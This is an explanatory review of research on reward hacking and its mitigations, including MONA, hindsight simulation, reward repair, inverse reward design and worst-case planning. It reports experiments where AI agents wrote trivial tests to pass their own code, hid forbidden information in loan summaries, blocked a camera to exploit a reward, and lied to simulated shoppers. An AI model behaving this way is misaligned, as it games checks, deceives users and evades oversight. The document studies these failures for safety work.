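Short-sighted training doesn't necessarily produce short-sighted behaviour. Language models learn to predict one word at a time and still write coherent paragraphs. The paper also shows that MONA can outperform the overseer. If the approval for each step equals the reward an expert would earn by taking over after that step, an agent that always picks the step with the highest approval earns at least as much as the expert. If the expert's policy is optimal, so is the agent's. Real overseers don't know these values exactly, so the result is little guide to what typical approval will achieve.

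### Writing one's own tests

The researchers tested MONA in small environments built so that ordinary training would lead to a multi-step exploit. In the first, a language model had to solve simple programming problems in two steps, first writing ten test cases and then writing code to pass them. The model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, was already good at such tasks, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement.

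A second language model scored the tests from 0 to 1 for whether they were valid and correct, but did not check whether they covered the problem. The reward for the code was the share of tests it passed, all written by the model being trained, with a small penalty for length. Both training methods used these rewards. In ordinary training, the reward for the code also reinforced writing tests that were easy to pass. Under MONA, each step got credit only for its own reward, and the score for the tests served as approval.

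After about 500 training steps, the ordinary model had learned to write easy tests. When asked for a program to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and then submitted code that returned its input unchanged. Every test was correct and the code passed all of them. Later in training, it settled on code that returned a constant. The MONA model sorted the list. Over ten runs of each method, ordinary training earned more of the measured reward but did worse on good tests the researchers had kept back.

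Both models tried the exploit during training, but only ordinary training reinforced it. The experiment involved no people, but the exploit has the same structure as a recommender changing a user's tastes. The agent first shapes the standard it will be judged by, then meets that standard with little effort. In a second experiment, on loan applications, ordinary training taught a model to hide forbidden information in a summary and use it in a later decision, but training with MONA did not.

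### Blocking the camera

Two-step tasks can't show what happens as the horizon grows, so the researchers also used a simulated four-by-four grid. The agent is meant to push one of two boxes into a hole. It earns 1 for each box that goes in and loses 0.01 at every step. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box fall in, which normally limits the agent to one. If the agent first blocks the camera's view with a box, it can get both boxes into the hole and earn nearly 2.

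The researchers based the approval reward on how well a policy that did the task as intended could do from each position, and sometimes added random errors to imitate a less reliable overseer. They varied the horizon from one step to the full 50. At one step, with accurate approval, the agent pushed in a single box. As the horizon grew, it blocked the camera more often. With very noisy approval, an agent with a one-step horizon often failed at the task, but some intermediate horizon still gave good performance without the exploit. With no approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task. When blocking the camera took more boxes, longer horizons remained safe.

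In most of these tests, the agent's behaviour was calculated exactly, but the researchers also trained a neural network. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives the final figures from their published data. After ordinary training, the network used the exploit in 91.5% of episodes and behaved as intended in 7.7%. With MONA, the figures were 0% and 99.9%.

An agent might avoid an exploit only because it never finds one. To check this, the researchers started MONA training from a network that always blocked the camera. The network unlearned the habit about as quickly as a new network learned the task, which is good evidence that MONA changes which behaviour is rewarded. However, the approval in this environment was close to ideal because it came from a policy that already encoded the right behaviour.

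### Approval that depends on outcomes

An overseer who finds it hard to predict whether a step will turn out well might prefer to play the task out and see. The researchers tried this in the loan experiment. They had a frozen model, one that training no longer changed, make the decision from each summary, and used the reward for that decision as approval for the summary. The exploit came back because the trained model learned to convey the forbidden information through the tone of its summaries, which swayed the frozen model's decisions.

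Like decoupled approval, the idea breaks the link between the agent and its own later conduct. The agent can no longer coordinate with its future self, but it can still learn to steer the frozen model. An agent whose approval came from conversations with a simulated user would presumably learn to steer the simulated user in the same way.

*MONA* arranges the ways of forming approval in roughly decreasing order of safety:

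| How the overseer judges a step | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| Predicts whether it would help the overseer finish the task | The agent can use only plans that the overseer could carry out |
| Predicts whether it would help if the agent carried on | The agent loses plans whose point the overseer can't see |
| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | The predictor may foresee a high score without revealing that it comes from an exploit |
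| Finishes the task in a simulator | The agent can nudge the overseer into completing an exploit |
| Lets the agent finish the task in a simulator | Nearly all the incentives of ordinary training return |
| Waits for the real outcome | The method becomes ordinary training |

The researchers expect the second way to be right in many cases. They tested only a few points on this list and left the rest to others.

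In 2026, Heath replaced the ideal approval in the camera environment with a learned one. One model estimated the probability that a step belonged to the intended behaviour, another estimated the probability that it belonged to the exploit, and the approval was the first minus the second. The best agent trained this way never used the exploit, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath attributes this to too little training, which is plausible because the run lasted 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments. That the agent never used the exploit proves little, because an agent that mostly fails to push one box into a hole is unlikely to manage the longer manoeuvre the exploit requires. The second model also had to learn from labelled examples of the exploit, whereas MONA is meant for exploits that nobody has recognised.

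### Judging after the outcome

An approval reward depends on the overseer's prediction, which an agent can interfere with through what it tells the overseer. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) therefore recommend showing people what happened before asking them to judge, instead of relying on their predictions. Their main example is a shopping assistant, which customers usually rate at the end of the conversation, when they are guessing how well the purchase will turn out.

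Let $U(s)$ be how good the purchase is for the customer if the facts are $s$. The two kinds of feedback estimate

$$\text{foresight}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim b}[U(s)],\qquad \text{hindsight}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim P}[U(s)],$$

where $b$ is what the customer believes after the conversation, and $P$ is what a separate model of the world predicts without having seen the conversation. Suppose a television is worth 1 to a customer if it has a certain screen resolution and −1 if it doesn't. It doesn't, but the assistant makes the customer 90% sure that it does. The foresight value is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and the hindsight value is −1. The lie raises only the first.

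The method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, has a language model simulate the customer's choice and its result, and then collects the rating. In the experiments, a language model also played the customer. An assistant trained on immediate ratings learned to claim features that the products lacked, and the average value to simulated customers ended at −0.71, on a scale where buying nothing scores 0 and buying an unsuitable product scores −1. With hindsight simulation, the average was 0.18. It was still 0.12 when the much weaker assistant model ran the simulation, which fits the argument that simulation errors do limited harm if the assistant can't influence them.

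Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with another pair of assistants trained in the two ways:

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the purchase | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People liked the two assistants about equally until they found out what they had bought. This is the best evidence from real people in this area, and it shows that an immediate rating may reveal little.

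The two research groups give nearly opposite advice. Liang and colleagues prove that hindsight gets closer to the true value the further it reaches. If future rewards count for 10% less at each step and vary by at most 1, the possible error in comparing two policies falls from about 3.1 with ten steps of hindsight to 0.05 with fifty. *MONA* responds that hindsight helps against single-step exploits, such as a false claim in one answer, but brings back multi-step exploits, as the frozen model did. For future superhuman systems, its researchers would keep to foresight and deal with single-step exploits by giving overseers better tools for checking answers.

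Both experiments are sound, but they differ in what the agent could corrupt. A shopping assistant can't change a television's resolution, so showing it to customers can only help them. In the loan experiment, the measure of a good outcome was faulty because it rewarded decisions that used the forbidden information, and judging the summaries by outcomes passed that fault on to them. Hindsight is also unsuitable when the agent has changed the person who judges the outcome. If Bob rates the agent after it has turned him into a conspiracy theorist, he will rate it highly, which is the weakness of final reward described earlier. A designer could reasonably use hindsight for facts that the agent can't alter and foresight for effects on people's opinions and tastes.

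### What a short horizon gives up

MONA does not prevent exploits that take only a single step. In the programming task, the model could still have written code that checked for the ten test inputs and returned stored answers, which needs no preparation in the first step. The researchers argue that such tricks are usually easier to spot, and that designers should make steps no larger than an overseer can evaluate. This is hard to do when the agent can influence people, since a single well-written message can mislead someone. An overseer may want the agent to explain each step before approving it, but the researchers warn that explanations also make it easier to get a bad step approved.

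The method also discards good plans that the overseer can't recognise as good. AlphaGo's famous move, which looked like a mistake to expert players, would have earned little approval in advance. A tutor that had found an unfamiliar but effective way of teaching would be restricted in the same way. Designers can let the agent use some of these plans by counting a few steps of real reward and adding approval for what comes after, but this also allows exploits that fit within those steps.

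A short horizon also does not guarantee that multi-step exploits disappear. An agent may take the first step of an exploit for other reasons, and then find that the second step increases its reward. A language model may also have acquired habits before this training that lead it to exploits the training never rewarded. The researchers consider accidental exploits much less dangerous than ones an agent has been optimised to find.

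In 2025, MONA's designers did not recommend it for existing systems, because mistakes still did little harm and developers could usually detect an exploit and change the reward. They saw a case for using it where even rare, disguised failures would be unacceptable and nobody trusted monitoring to catch them all. They warn that training an agent against an imperfect monitor can teach it to hide an exploit instead of giving it up, much as weak antibiotics select for resistant bacteria.

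## Repairing the written reward and planning under doubt about it

Most designers respond to a bad strategy by editing the reward. They train the agent, watch what it does, add a term penalizing whatever they dislike, and train it again. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, suspect that this process can eventually produce a usable reward, but they call it slow and ad hoc. It also takes expertise in reinforcement learning that a doctor or traffic planner may not have.

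### Adding a term for each failure

A patch is enough when the agent has only a few ways to exploit the reward and the designer can see them all. It would probably be enough for the boat that circled to hit the same blocks, because rewarding each block only once would give the boat no further reward for circling.

Patches work less well when many strategies lead to the same gain. *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, describes a designer who penalises one bad strategy, sees the agent switch to another, and has to penalise that one too. A post titled *nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* says that the replacement will often be as close as possible to the banned strategy and may be just as dangerous.

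Suppose the designer of the merging car adds a penalty of 6 for merging less than 10 metres ahead of another driver. The numbers are invented.

| Strategy | Written reward | With the penalty | With twice the driver's loss subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge 5 m ahead | 9 | 3 | −1 |
| Merge 11 m ahead, then slow down | 8 | 8 | −2 |
| Drive across both lanes | 7 | 7 | −1 |
| Wait | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The patched car merges 11 metres ahead and still makes the driver brake. A courtesy term is also a patch, but it works here because it penalises the driver's loss no matter how the car causes it.

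Patching is particularly weak when an agent exploits its model of people. The agent can make someone brake, click or agree in many ways, so blocking one seldom removes its gain. The designer also has to notice the failure first, which is hard if it is a gradual change in users' opinions that no log records.

### Terms that cannot change the best strategy

Designers also add terms to speed up learning. A robot that earns reward only at its destination may wander for a long time before it gets there, so the designer gives it some reward for progress. This is called *reward shaping*. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a kind of shaping that never changes which policy is best. The designer gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its *potential*, and adds this reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$:

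$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards. Over $T$ steps, the added rewards sum to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big]=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0).$$

The intermediate potentials cancel, because each step adds a potential that the next step subtracts. If the task ends, the first term is zero because the designer gives every final state a potential of zero. If the task never ends, the discount shrinks the first term to zero. In both cases only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, and it is the same for every policy.

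Potential-based shaping keeps the added reward from creating a new exploit. Suppose an app earns 1 for each point its user's mood rises and loses nothing when it falls. The app can upset the user, taking their mood from 7 to 3, then cheer them up and collect 4, as often as it likes. If mood is the potential and there is no discount, the app loses 4 for the fall and gains 4 for the recovery, so the cycle earns it nothing.

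The same theorem means that shaping of this kind can't remove an exploit that is already optimal. In the first merging example, merging earned the car 9 and waiting earned it 4. With a starting potential of 3, these become 6 and 1, and the car still merges. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other added reward may change the best policy, unless the designer knows more about the environment. A designer who wants to remove an exploit has to change the best policy, and so gives up the guarantee that the new term won't create other problems.

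*Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chu, 2026) applies shaping to language models. On a test of instruction-following, the model trained with shaping had a win rate of 90.8%, compared with 84.3% for the same training without shaping. Chu argues that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, but this is guaranteed only if every finished answer has the same potential. All the potentials cancel except those of the prompt and the finished answer, and the finished answer depends on the policy. If the guarantee did hold, a chatbot whose original reward favoured flattery would still do best by flattering.

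### Building the reward from outcomes

Reward shaping means rewarding an agent for the steps the designer expects to lead to success. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, object that this builds people's ideas of how to do a task into the reward, which should describe the intended result instead. Their procedure for writing a reward has three steps.

The designer first lists the objectives and keeps asking why each one matters. "Avoid traffic" is meant to save time, and "drive smoothly" to keep the passenger comfortable. The designer then finds measurable outcomes for these deeper objectives, such as trip duration, cost, peak acceleration and passenger satisfaction.

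The second step removes duplication. The designer draws a causal graph of the outcomes and gives each a score, which may reflect how hard it is to measure. An outcome is *covered* if the designer chooses it or if all its direct causes are covered. A standard algorithm then finds the set with the lowest total score that covers everything the designer cares about.

The third step sets the weights by asking someone to compare hypothetical results, such as a 20-minute trip for $15 and a 30-minute trip for $5. If they prefer the cheaper trip, saving ten minutes is worth at most $10 to them, which rules out some weights. The procedure picks each question to rule out a large share of the remaining weights.

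Shi and Knox present the process and its theory but don't report a trial with real designers. Asking why each objective matters could reveal a loss that the first draft of a reward left out, but only if someone thinks of the person who bears it. Their own driving example covers time, money, collisions and the passenger's comfort, but doesn't mention the driver who has to brake.

Passenger satisfaction is also risky to reward, because an agent may be able to raise it by influencing the passenger. When an agent can game the measures, Shi and Knox recommend using several of them, chosen so that the agent can raise them all only by doing roughly what the designer wants. This helps less if one change in a person raises every measure, as a good mood might raise ratings, tips and repeat bookings.

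The second step offers better protection, though Shi and Knox do not present it that way. If satisfaction depends on acceleration and delay, rewarding those two accounts for it, and the agent gains no reward by changing the passenger's opinion. The algorithm will choose acceleration and delay if they have a lower cost, so a designer could assign a high cost to anything the agent can manipulate.

### Repairing the reward from comparisons

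Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues automate patching. Their method, *preference-based reward repair*, keeps the written reward and learns a correction $g$ to add to it. It needs a *reference policy*, such as an existing system or a rough imitation of human behaviour, for comparison. Each round has four steps:

1. Train an agent on the written reward plus the current correction.
2. Record runs of this agent and of the reference policy.
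3. Ask a judge which run is better in each pair.
4. Fit a new correction to all the answers so far, and start again.

Many corrections would fit the same answers from a judge. Suppose the written reward gives 10 to an exploit, 6 to the reference policy's behaviour and 8 to a third strategy, which the designer would like best. The judge prefers the reference behaviour to the exploit. Raising the reference behaviour's reward to 11 would fit this answer, but the agent would then copy that behaviour and never try the third strategy. Lowering the exploit's reward to 5 would also fit, and the agent would then choose the third strategy.

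The method favours the second kind of correction by minimising

$$L_{\text{pref}}(g)+\lambda_1\operatorname*{mean}_{\text{agree}}\big[g(\tau_1)^2+g(\tau_2)^2\big]+\lambda_2\operatorname*{mean}_{\text{disagree}}\big[g(\tau_{\text{better}})^2\big].$$

$L_{\text{pref}}$ measures how badly the corrected reward predicts the judge's answers, and $g(\tau)$ is the total correction for a run $\tau$. The second term penalizes corrections on pairs where the written reward already agreed with the judge. On pairs where they disagreed, the third term penalizes corrections to the run the judge preferred, so the repair mostly lowers the reward of the other run. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ shrink as the repair proceeds, which makes it easier to raise the reward in case it was written too low somewhere.

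The researchers tested the method in four simulations with known exploits:

| Task | Fault in the written reward | Resulting behaviour | Comparisons per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic rules | Omits the political cost of lockdowns | Keeps strict rules when infections are low | 6,241 |
| Insulin doses | Puts treatment costs first | Sacrifices the patient's health to save money | 1,521 |
| Motorway traffic | Rewards average speed | Blocks the slip road so that nobody else can join | 361 |
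| Watering tomatoes | Counts tomatoes that only look watered | Goes to a sprinkler that makes them all look watered | 361 |

After two rounds, the repaired rewards produced much better behaviour than every alternative in three of the four tasks, and matched the best alternative in the traffic task. The alternatives included learning a reward from scratch and learning a correction without the reference policy. In the tomato task, the method without the reference policy kept raising the reward for the tomatoes on the way to the sprinkler and never explored the rest of the grid. The agent with the repaired reward did better than the reference policy in all four tasks. The reference policy can be poor, and even a randomly initialised one worked about as well.

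The repairs have limits. In the insulin task, training for much longer on the repaired reward eventually made the agent worse, presumably because it had found another fault in the reward. The method also failed when the starting reward was random. Every judgement came from a program that knew the intended reward, with some random error added to its judgements. In the pandemic task, the program compared 6,241 pairs of simulated pandemics in each round, which a group of people is unlikely to do.

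Blocking the slip road is the closest of these cases to exploiting a human model, because the agent gains by holding other drivers back. Comparisons corrected it, and they should work as well on any effect that a judge can see in a recording. But a judge may not notice a slow change in someone's opinions, and Influenced Bob would mark the run with the conspiracy content as better. The correction also can't penalise a change in opinions that the software doesn't record.

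### Inferring what the designer meant

Repair begins after somebody has seen a failure, but an agent can also doubt its reward from the start. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants. It is good evidence about the situations the designer had in mind when writing it and weak evidence about others.

They describe a reward by a list of weights on features, such as the number of grass squares a robot crosses. Let $\tilde w$ be the written weights, $w$ a guess at the intended ones, and $\tilde M$ the setting the designer had in mind. An agent that follows $\tilde w$ in $\tilde M$ will collect certain feature totals on average, written $\tilde\phi$. The model assumes that designers tend to write rewards which produce good behaviour in that setting. By Bayes' rule,

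$$P(w\mid\tilde w,\tilde M)\propto P(w)\,\frac{\exp(\beta\,w\cdot\tilde\phi)}{Z(w)}.$$

$P(w)$ is the prior probability of the weights, and $\beta$ is how skilled the agent assumes the designer is. $Z(w)$ sums the same exponential over every reward the designer could have written. Computing it exactly requires solving a planning problem for each of those rewards, so the researchers approximate it, for instance by using a random sample of the rewards.

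In their main example, Alice writes a reward for a robot that should reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She has only grass and dirt in mind, but the robot later meets lava. Because the setting she had in mind contains no lava, no reward she could have written would have led the robot across it there. The weight on lava therefore cancels out of the formula, and the robot's uncertainty about it is unchanged.

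Suppose each dirt square gives a reward of −1, Alice's reward puts a weight of 0 on lava, and the robot considers −10, 0 and +10 equally plausible as lava's true weight.

| Route | Lava weight −10 | Lava weight 0 | Lava weight +10 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 dirt squares and 1 lava | −14 | −4 | 6 | −4 | −14 |
| 8 dirt squares | −8 | −8 | −8 | −8 | −8 |

A robot that takes the written reward literally crosses the lava. So does one that averages over the rewards its designer might have meant, because averaging discards its uncertainty about them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the robot choose the route with the best worst case across those rewards, so it goes around the lava.

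A planner that chooses the option with the best worst case needs a baseline to compare options against. Without one, adding a constant to a feature can change its choice, though the same change makes no difference to an ordinary planner. In the researchers' trials, comparing routes against the average behaviour in the design setting worked best.

The reward was written for grid maps that were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the robots were then tested on maps with 5% lava. The cautious robot avoided lava far more often than the literal one, even when it had no label for lava and saw only 50 raw measurements per square. Both robots did worse when the terrain was first labelled by a classifier that knew only dirt, grass and target. The literal robot did worse because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target. The cautious robot had a harder inference to make, because it had to use a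 weighted sum of the raw measurements to explain behaviour planned from the classifier's labels.

Another test more closely resembles the problem of influence. Two sensors gave matching readings in the design setting but different readings later, and Alice's reward relied on one of them. The robot inferred that she might have meant either sensor, so it went to a target that both detected. Ratings and real satisfaction could likewise diverge once an agent learns to influence ratings. An agent that measured both would have reason to look for actions that improve both.

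Inverse reward design can therefore catch exploitation of a human model when the influence did not occur in the setting where the reward was designed. If a designer tested a recommender on simulated users with fixed opinions, the reward gives no evidence about how the designer values changes in opinion, so a cautious recommender would avoid causing them. This requires that the features include opinions and that the agent know the design setting. If the recommender was already shifting opinions in that setting, the method assumes the designer was content with it.

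The caution also applies to good surprises. The researchers admit that their robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold, and a tutor built this way might avoid an unfamiliar kind of progress in its pupil. They suggest having the agent ask the designer about such cases.

### Staying close to a trusted policy

A simpler way to be cautious is to keep the agent near behaviour that people already accept. The agent maximises

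$$J(\pi,\tilde R)-\beta\,D(\pi,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $J$ is the expected return under the written reward $\tilde R$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a trusted policy, $D$ measures how far the agent departs from it, and $\beta$ is a penalty weight. Developers commonly train language models this way, with the KL divergence between the two models' outputs as $D$.

That measure depends on how unusual an answer is, not on how it affects the reader. If the trusted model flatters the user in one answer out of five, a model that always flatters has a divergence of log 5, or about 1.6, per answer. An equally common but harmless habit would receive the same penalty.

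*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) compares how often the agent's policy and the trusted policy reach each combination of state and action. If the state includes the user's opinions, this version penalises the agent for leading the user to opinions that the trusted policy seldom produces, even if each message looks ordinary.

They also use the trusted policy to define reward hacking. The written and intended rewards have some positive correlation $r$ over the situations that the trusted policy visits. Hacking occurs when an agent optimised for the written reward earns less of the intended reward than the trusted policy does. To prevent it, they maximise

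$$J(\pi,\tilde R)-\sigma\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_{\text{ref}})}.$$

Here $\mu$ is how often a policy visits each situation, $\chi^2$ measures how much two policies differ in these frequencies, and $\sigma$ is the spread of the written reward under the trusted policy. The weaker the correlation, the more closely the agent has to follow the trusted policy.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that this method needs a trusted policy that is already fairly good. If the policy is poor, a large penalty keeps the agent's performance poor, and a small one lets the agent exploit the reward. Similarly, if the trusted policy is last year's recommender, the agent may go on influencing people as much as that recommender did.

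### Planning for the worst plausible reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, start from the same definition but plan for every reward whose correlation with the written one is $r$. The agent picks the policy with the highest worst-case return across these rewards.

That worst case has a formula. Rescale the written reward so that it has mean 0 and spread 1 under the trusted policy, and call it $P$. Any reward that has correlation $r$ with it, on the same scale, can be written as

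$$R=rP+\sqrt{1-r^2}\,N,$$

where $N$ is uncorrelated with $P$. An imagined adversary chooses $N$ to be as bad as possible for the agent. The more the agent's behaviour departs from the trusted policy in ways that $P$ does not account for, the more harm $N$ can do. The agent therefore maximises

$$r\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[P]-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_{\text{ref}})-\mathbb{E}_\pi[P]^2}.$$

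If $r=0.6$, then $\sqrt{1-r^2}=0.8$. A modest plan with a written reward of 1 and a $\chi^2$ of 1.25 scores 0.6 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.2. A bolder plan with a written reward of 2 and a $\chi^2$ of 13 scores 1.2 − 0.8 × 3 = −1.2, so the agent chooses the modest plan.

During training, a second network estimates how much more often the agent visits each situation than the trusted policy does. The algorithm uses this estimate to compute the score above, updates the agent, and repeats. Liu and colleagues tested the algorithm on versions of the four tasks in the table of exploits and on a language model. For the language model, a small reward model supplied the written reward and a much larger one represented the intended reward. In the results, the trusted policy scores 0 on both measures.

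| Task | Intended reward, staying close | Intended reward, worst-case planning | Worst case, staying close | Worst case, worst-case planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 16.91 | 12.70 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −1.04 | 1.25 | −5,310,000 | −63 |
| Insulin | 6,000 | 6,300 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Tomatoes | 6.28 | 4.56 | −1.51 | −1.37 |
| Language model | 8.30 | 5.38 | −1.84 | −0.10 |

Worst-case planning greatly improved the worst case in most tasks, which is what the researchers trained it to do. It earned less of the intended reward than the older method in three of the five tasks. That comparison favours the older method, though, because its penalty weight was chosen by checking the intended reward, which a real designer couldn't do.

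The worst-case figures are all below zero, even for the new method. The trusted policy scores exactly 0, so keeping it would have been safer by this measure than using any of the trained agents. The worst-case planners beat the trusted policy on the intended reward in all five tasks, but the theory did not guarantee this.

The designer also has to choose $r$, and a poor choice hurts performance. In the traffic task, Liu and colleagues tried nine values from 0.1 to 0.9, and the agent beat the trusted policy on the intended reward only at 0.3 and 0.4. They suggest starting with a moderate value, or estimating $r$ from a sample of situations for which somebody has supplied the intended reward.

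A second version assumes that the intended reward is a weighted sum of known features. This rules out many far-fetched rewards, and the worst case rose above zero, to 0.20 in traffic and 0.65 in the pandemic task. When the researchers allowed for features missing from the written reward, such as the political damage from lockdowns, the worst cases fell to −0.12 and −0.17. A car designer who forgets the other driver's lost time would also be leaving out a feature.

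Worst-case planning can discourage an agent from influencing people if that influence leads them into states that the trusted policy rarely produces and the software records those states. But accounting for doubt about the reward doesn't correct the agent's predictions. A car can allow for every plausible view of how bad it is to make someone brake and still wrongly predict that the driver will brake in time.

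## Guarding against errors in the model of the person

Like the courtesy term, most corrections to the reward rely on the human model's predictions. A single error in the model can therefore make a harmful plan look both high in reward and less harmful than it is.

### Why planning finds the errors

A planning agent picks the plan with the highest estimate, and an estimate can be high either because the plan is good or because the model overrates it. If the agent picked plans at random, the model's errors would tend to cancel out.

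Suppose an agent compares 100 plans that all have a true value of 0, and the model's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The best-looking plan will have an estimate of about 2.5 on average, so the agent expects 2.5 and gets 0. Searching more widely makes the disappointment larger:

| Plans compared | Average overestimate for the best-looking plan |
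|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 |

The mistake is harmless here because every plan is equally good, but it becomes harmful when the model is least accurate about the worst plans. Suppose 90 of the plans are familiar, and the model's estimates of their value have errors with standard deviation 0.5. The other ten are unlike anything in the data, with errors of standard deviation 3, and their true value is −2. The best estimate will be about 1.2 among the familiar plans and about 2.6 among the unfamiliar ones, so the agent usually picks an unfamiliar plan and does 2 worse than it would have with a familiar one. Strategies that pressure or mislead people are often unfamiliar, because the people in the data seldom faced them.

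A penalty computed from the same model has the same weakness. Suppose the agent subtracts λ times the estimated harm from the estimated reward, both estimates have independent errors of standard deviation 1, and the 100 plans are equally harmful. The model then underestimates the chosen plan's harm by about 1.8 when λ = 1 and by about 2.2 when λ = 2. A larger λ still steers the agent away from harm that the model detects, but it also steers the agent more strongly toward plans whose harm the model underestimates. Similarly, the learned preference model for recommenders described earlier was most misleading about a recommender trained inside it.

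### Learning the habits of a simulated user

Language-model agents now often train by talking to a simulated user, which serves as their model of a person. In *LOGIGEN*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained agents to handle customer-service requests by talking to a simulated user and changing records in a database. The reward came from comparing the database with a target, so the user's approval did not raise it directly. The agent could still increase its reward by finding phrases that drew extra hints from the simulated user.

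The researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model twice, with DeepSeek-V3.2 simulating the user both times. The runs differed in the simulated user's *temperature*, which controls how randomly a language model picks its words. At 0.1 the user's replies were nearly deterministic, and at 1.0 they varied more. The researchers then tested both agents on τ²-Bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, with the user simulated either by DeepSeek-V3.2 or by GPT-4.1, which neither agent had trained with.

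The agent trained with the near-deterministic user earned more reward in training, and earned it sooner, than the agent trained with the more varied user. Its test scores also stayed high when DeepSeek-V3.2 played the user. When GPT-4.1 played the user, its score on retail tasks rose until about step 600 or 700 and then fell sharply, though the training reward did not reveal the problem. The scores of the agent trained with the more varied user held steady or improved with GPT-4.1, and eventually overtook the first agent's.

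Zeng and colleagues call this *user-simulator hacking*. They infer it from the scores, but an agent that had only overfitted to one model's phrasing could produce the same scores. Either way, the agent learned something that would not help it with other users. The paper's main result is a success rate of 79.5%, up from 40.7% before training. DeepSeek-V3.2 played the user in both training and that test, and the experiment shows that such a test can miss the problem.

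### How simulated users differ from people

GPT-4.1 is also a simulated user, so doing well with it does not prove that an agent will do well with people. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in 165 airline and retail tasks, then gave the same tasks to 31 language-model simulators. The same customer-service agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and more often with most general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%.

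The simulated customers were easier to serve than people. They tended to give all the relevant details at once, stay polite and try another approach when the agent made a mistake. Only 1.0% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29.0% of people's, and 49.0% were polite, compared with 15.3%. On an index of similarity to human users, the best simulator scored 76.0 out of 100, while groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7. Simulators also rated the agent more generously than people did. GPT-5.1's ratings of the agent's human-likeness were higher by 55% of the scale, which matters if a designer uses such ratings as a reward. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) warns that an agent can exploit a simulator's tendency to agree with the agent's errors.

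Newer simulators have not closed the gap between simulated users and people. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) reports that an agent built on GPT-5.5 succeeded 82.4–84.4% of the time with users played by three frontier models, against 63.6% with people. Zhou and colleagues measured the same 63.6% with an older agent, GPT-5.2. If *MIMESIS* took the figure from their study, some of the difference is due to the better agent.

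The gap also affects what agents learn. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained copies of one assistant with different simulated users and kept everything else the same. One simulator was a language model told to play a user. Another was the same model after further training on real users' messages to chatbots. In a study with 283 people, participants preferred the assistant trained with the first simulator over the untrained original 50.6% of the time, which is no better than chance. They preferred the assistant trained with the second simulator over the original 58.1% of the time. The first assistant also earned more reward as it trained, but that improvement did not carry over to people.

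### What behaviour cannot reveal

Better data would make these simulators more accurate, but some errors would remain even if a model predicted behaviour perfectly. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider an observer who already knows what a person would do in every situation and wants to work out what the person wants. The observer has to explain the behaviour $\pi$ by a reward function $R$ and a *planner* $p$, which here means the person's own way of turning wants into actions, including any biases:

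$$p(R)=\pi.$$

For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two. A driver who brakes when a car cuts in could fit all of these descriptions:

| What the driver wants | How the driver chooses actions |
|---|---|
| To avoid a collision | Sensibly |
| To have a collision | By always doing what serves that aim worst |
| Nothing in particular | By a fixed habit |
| To perform exactly these actions, for their own sake | Perfectly |

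The descriptions make the same predictions, so further observation can't separate them. Preferring the simplest description doesn't help either. Reversing both the wants and the planner makes a description barely longer, so the driver who wants a collision is about as simple to describe as the sensible one. The last two descriptions need little more than a record of the behaviour itself. A realistic description also has to specify which actions are mistakes and how large the mistakes are. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, without a full proof, that this makes it more complex than those two.

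Despite this result, agents may still be able to infer what people want. The driving researchers assumed that people are noisily optimal, and their car influenced real drivers roughly as planned. But the designers chose that assumption rather than deriving it from the data. Armstrong and Mindermann call it a *normative assumption*, and note that people must share many of these, because they often agree about when someone is acting irrationally. If the assumption is wrong, the agent will mistake people's errors for their wishes, or their wishes for errors.

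In this way, an assistant can override a person's preference while appearing to serve it. When Alice orders fast food after asking her assistant to refuse such requests, the assistant might decide that she is making a mistake and take the choice away from her. If it had soothed her worries about her health, it might instead decide that she now wants fast food, and her orders would be consistent with either conclusion.

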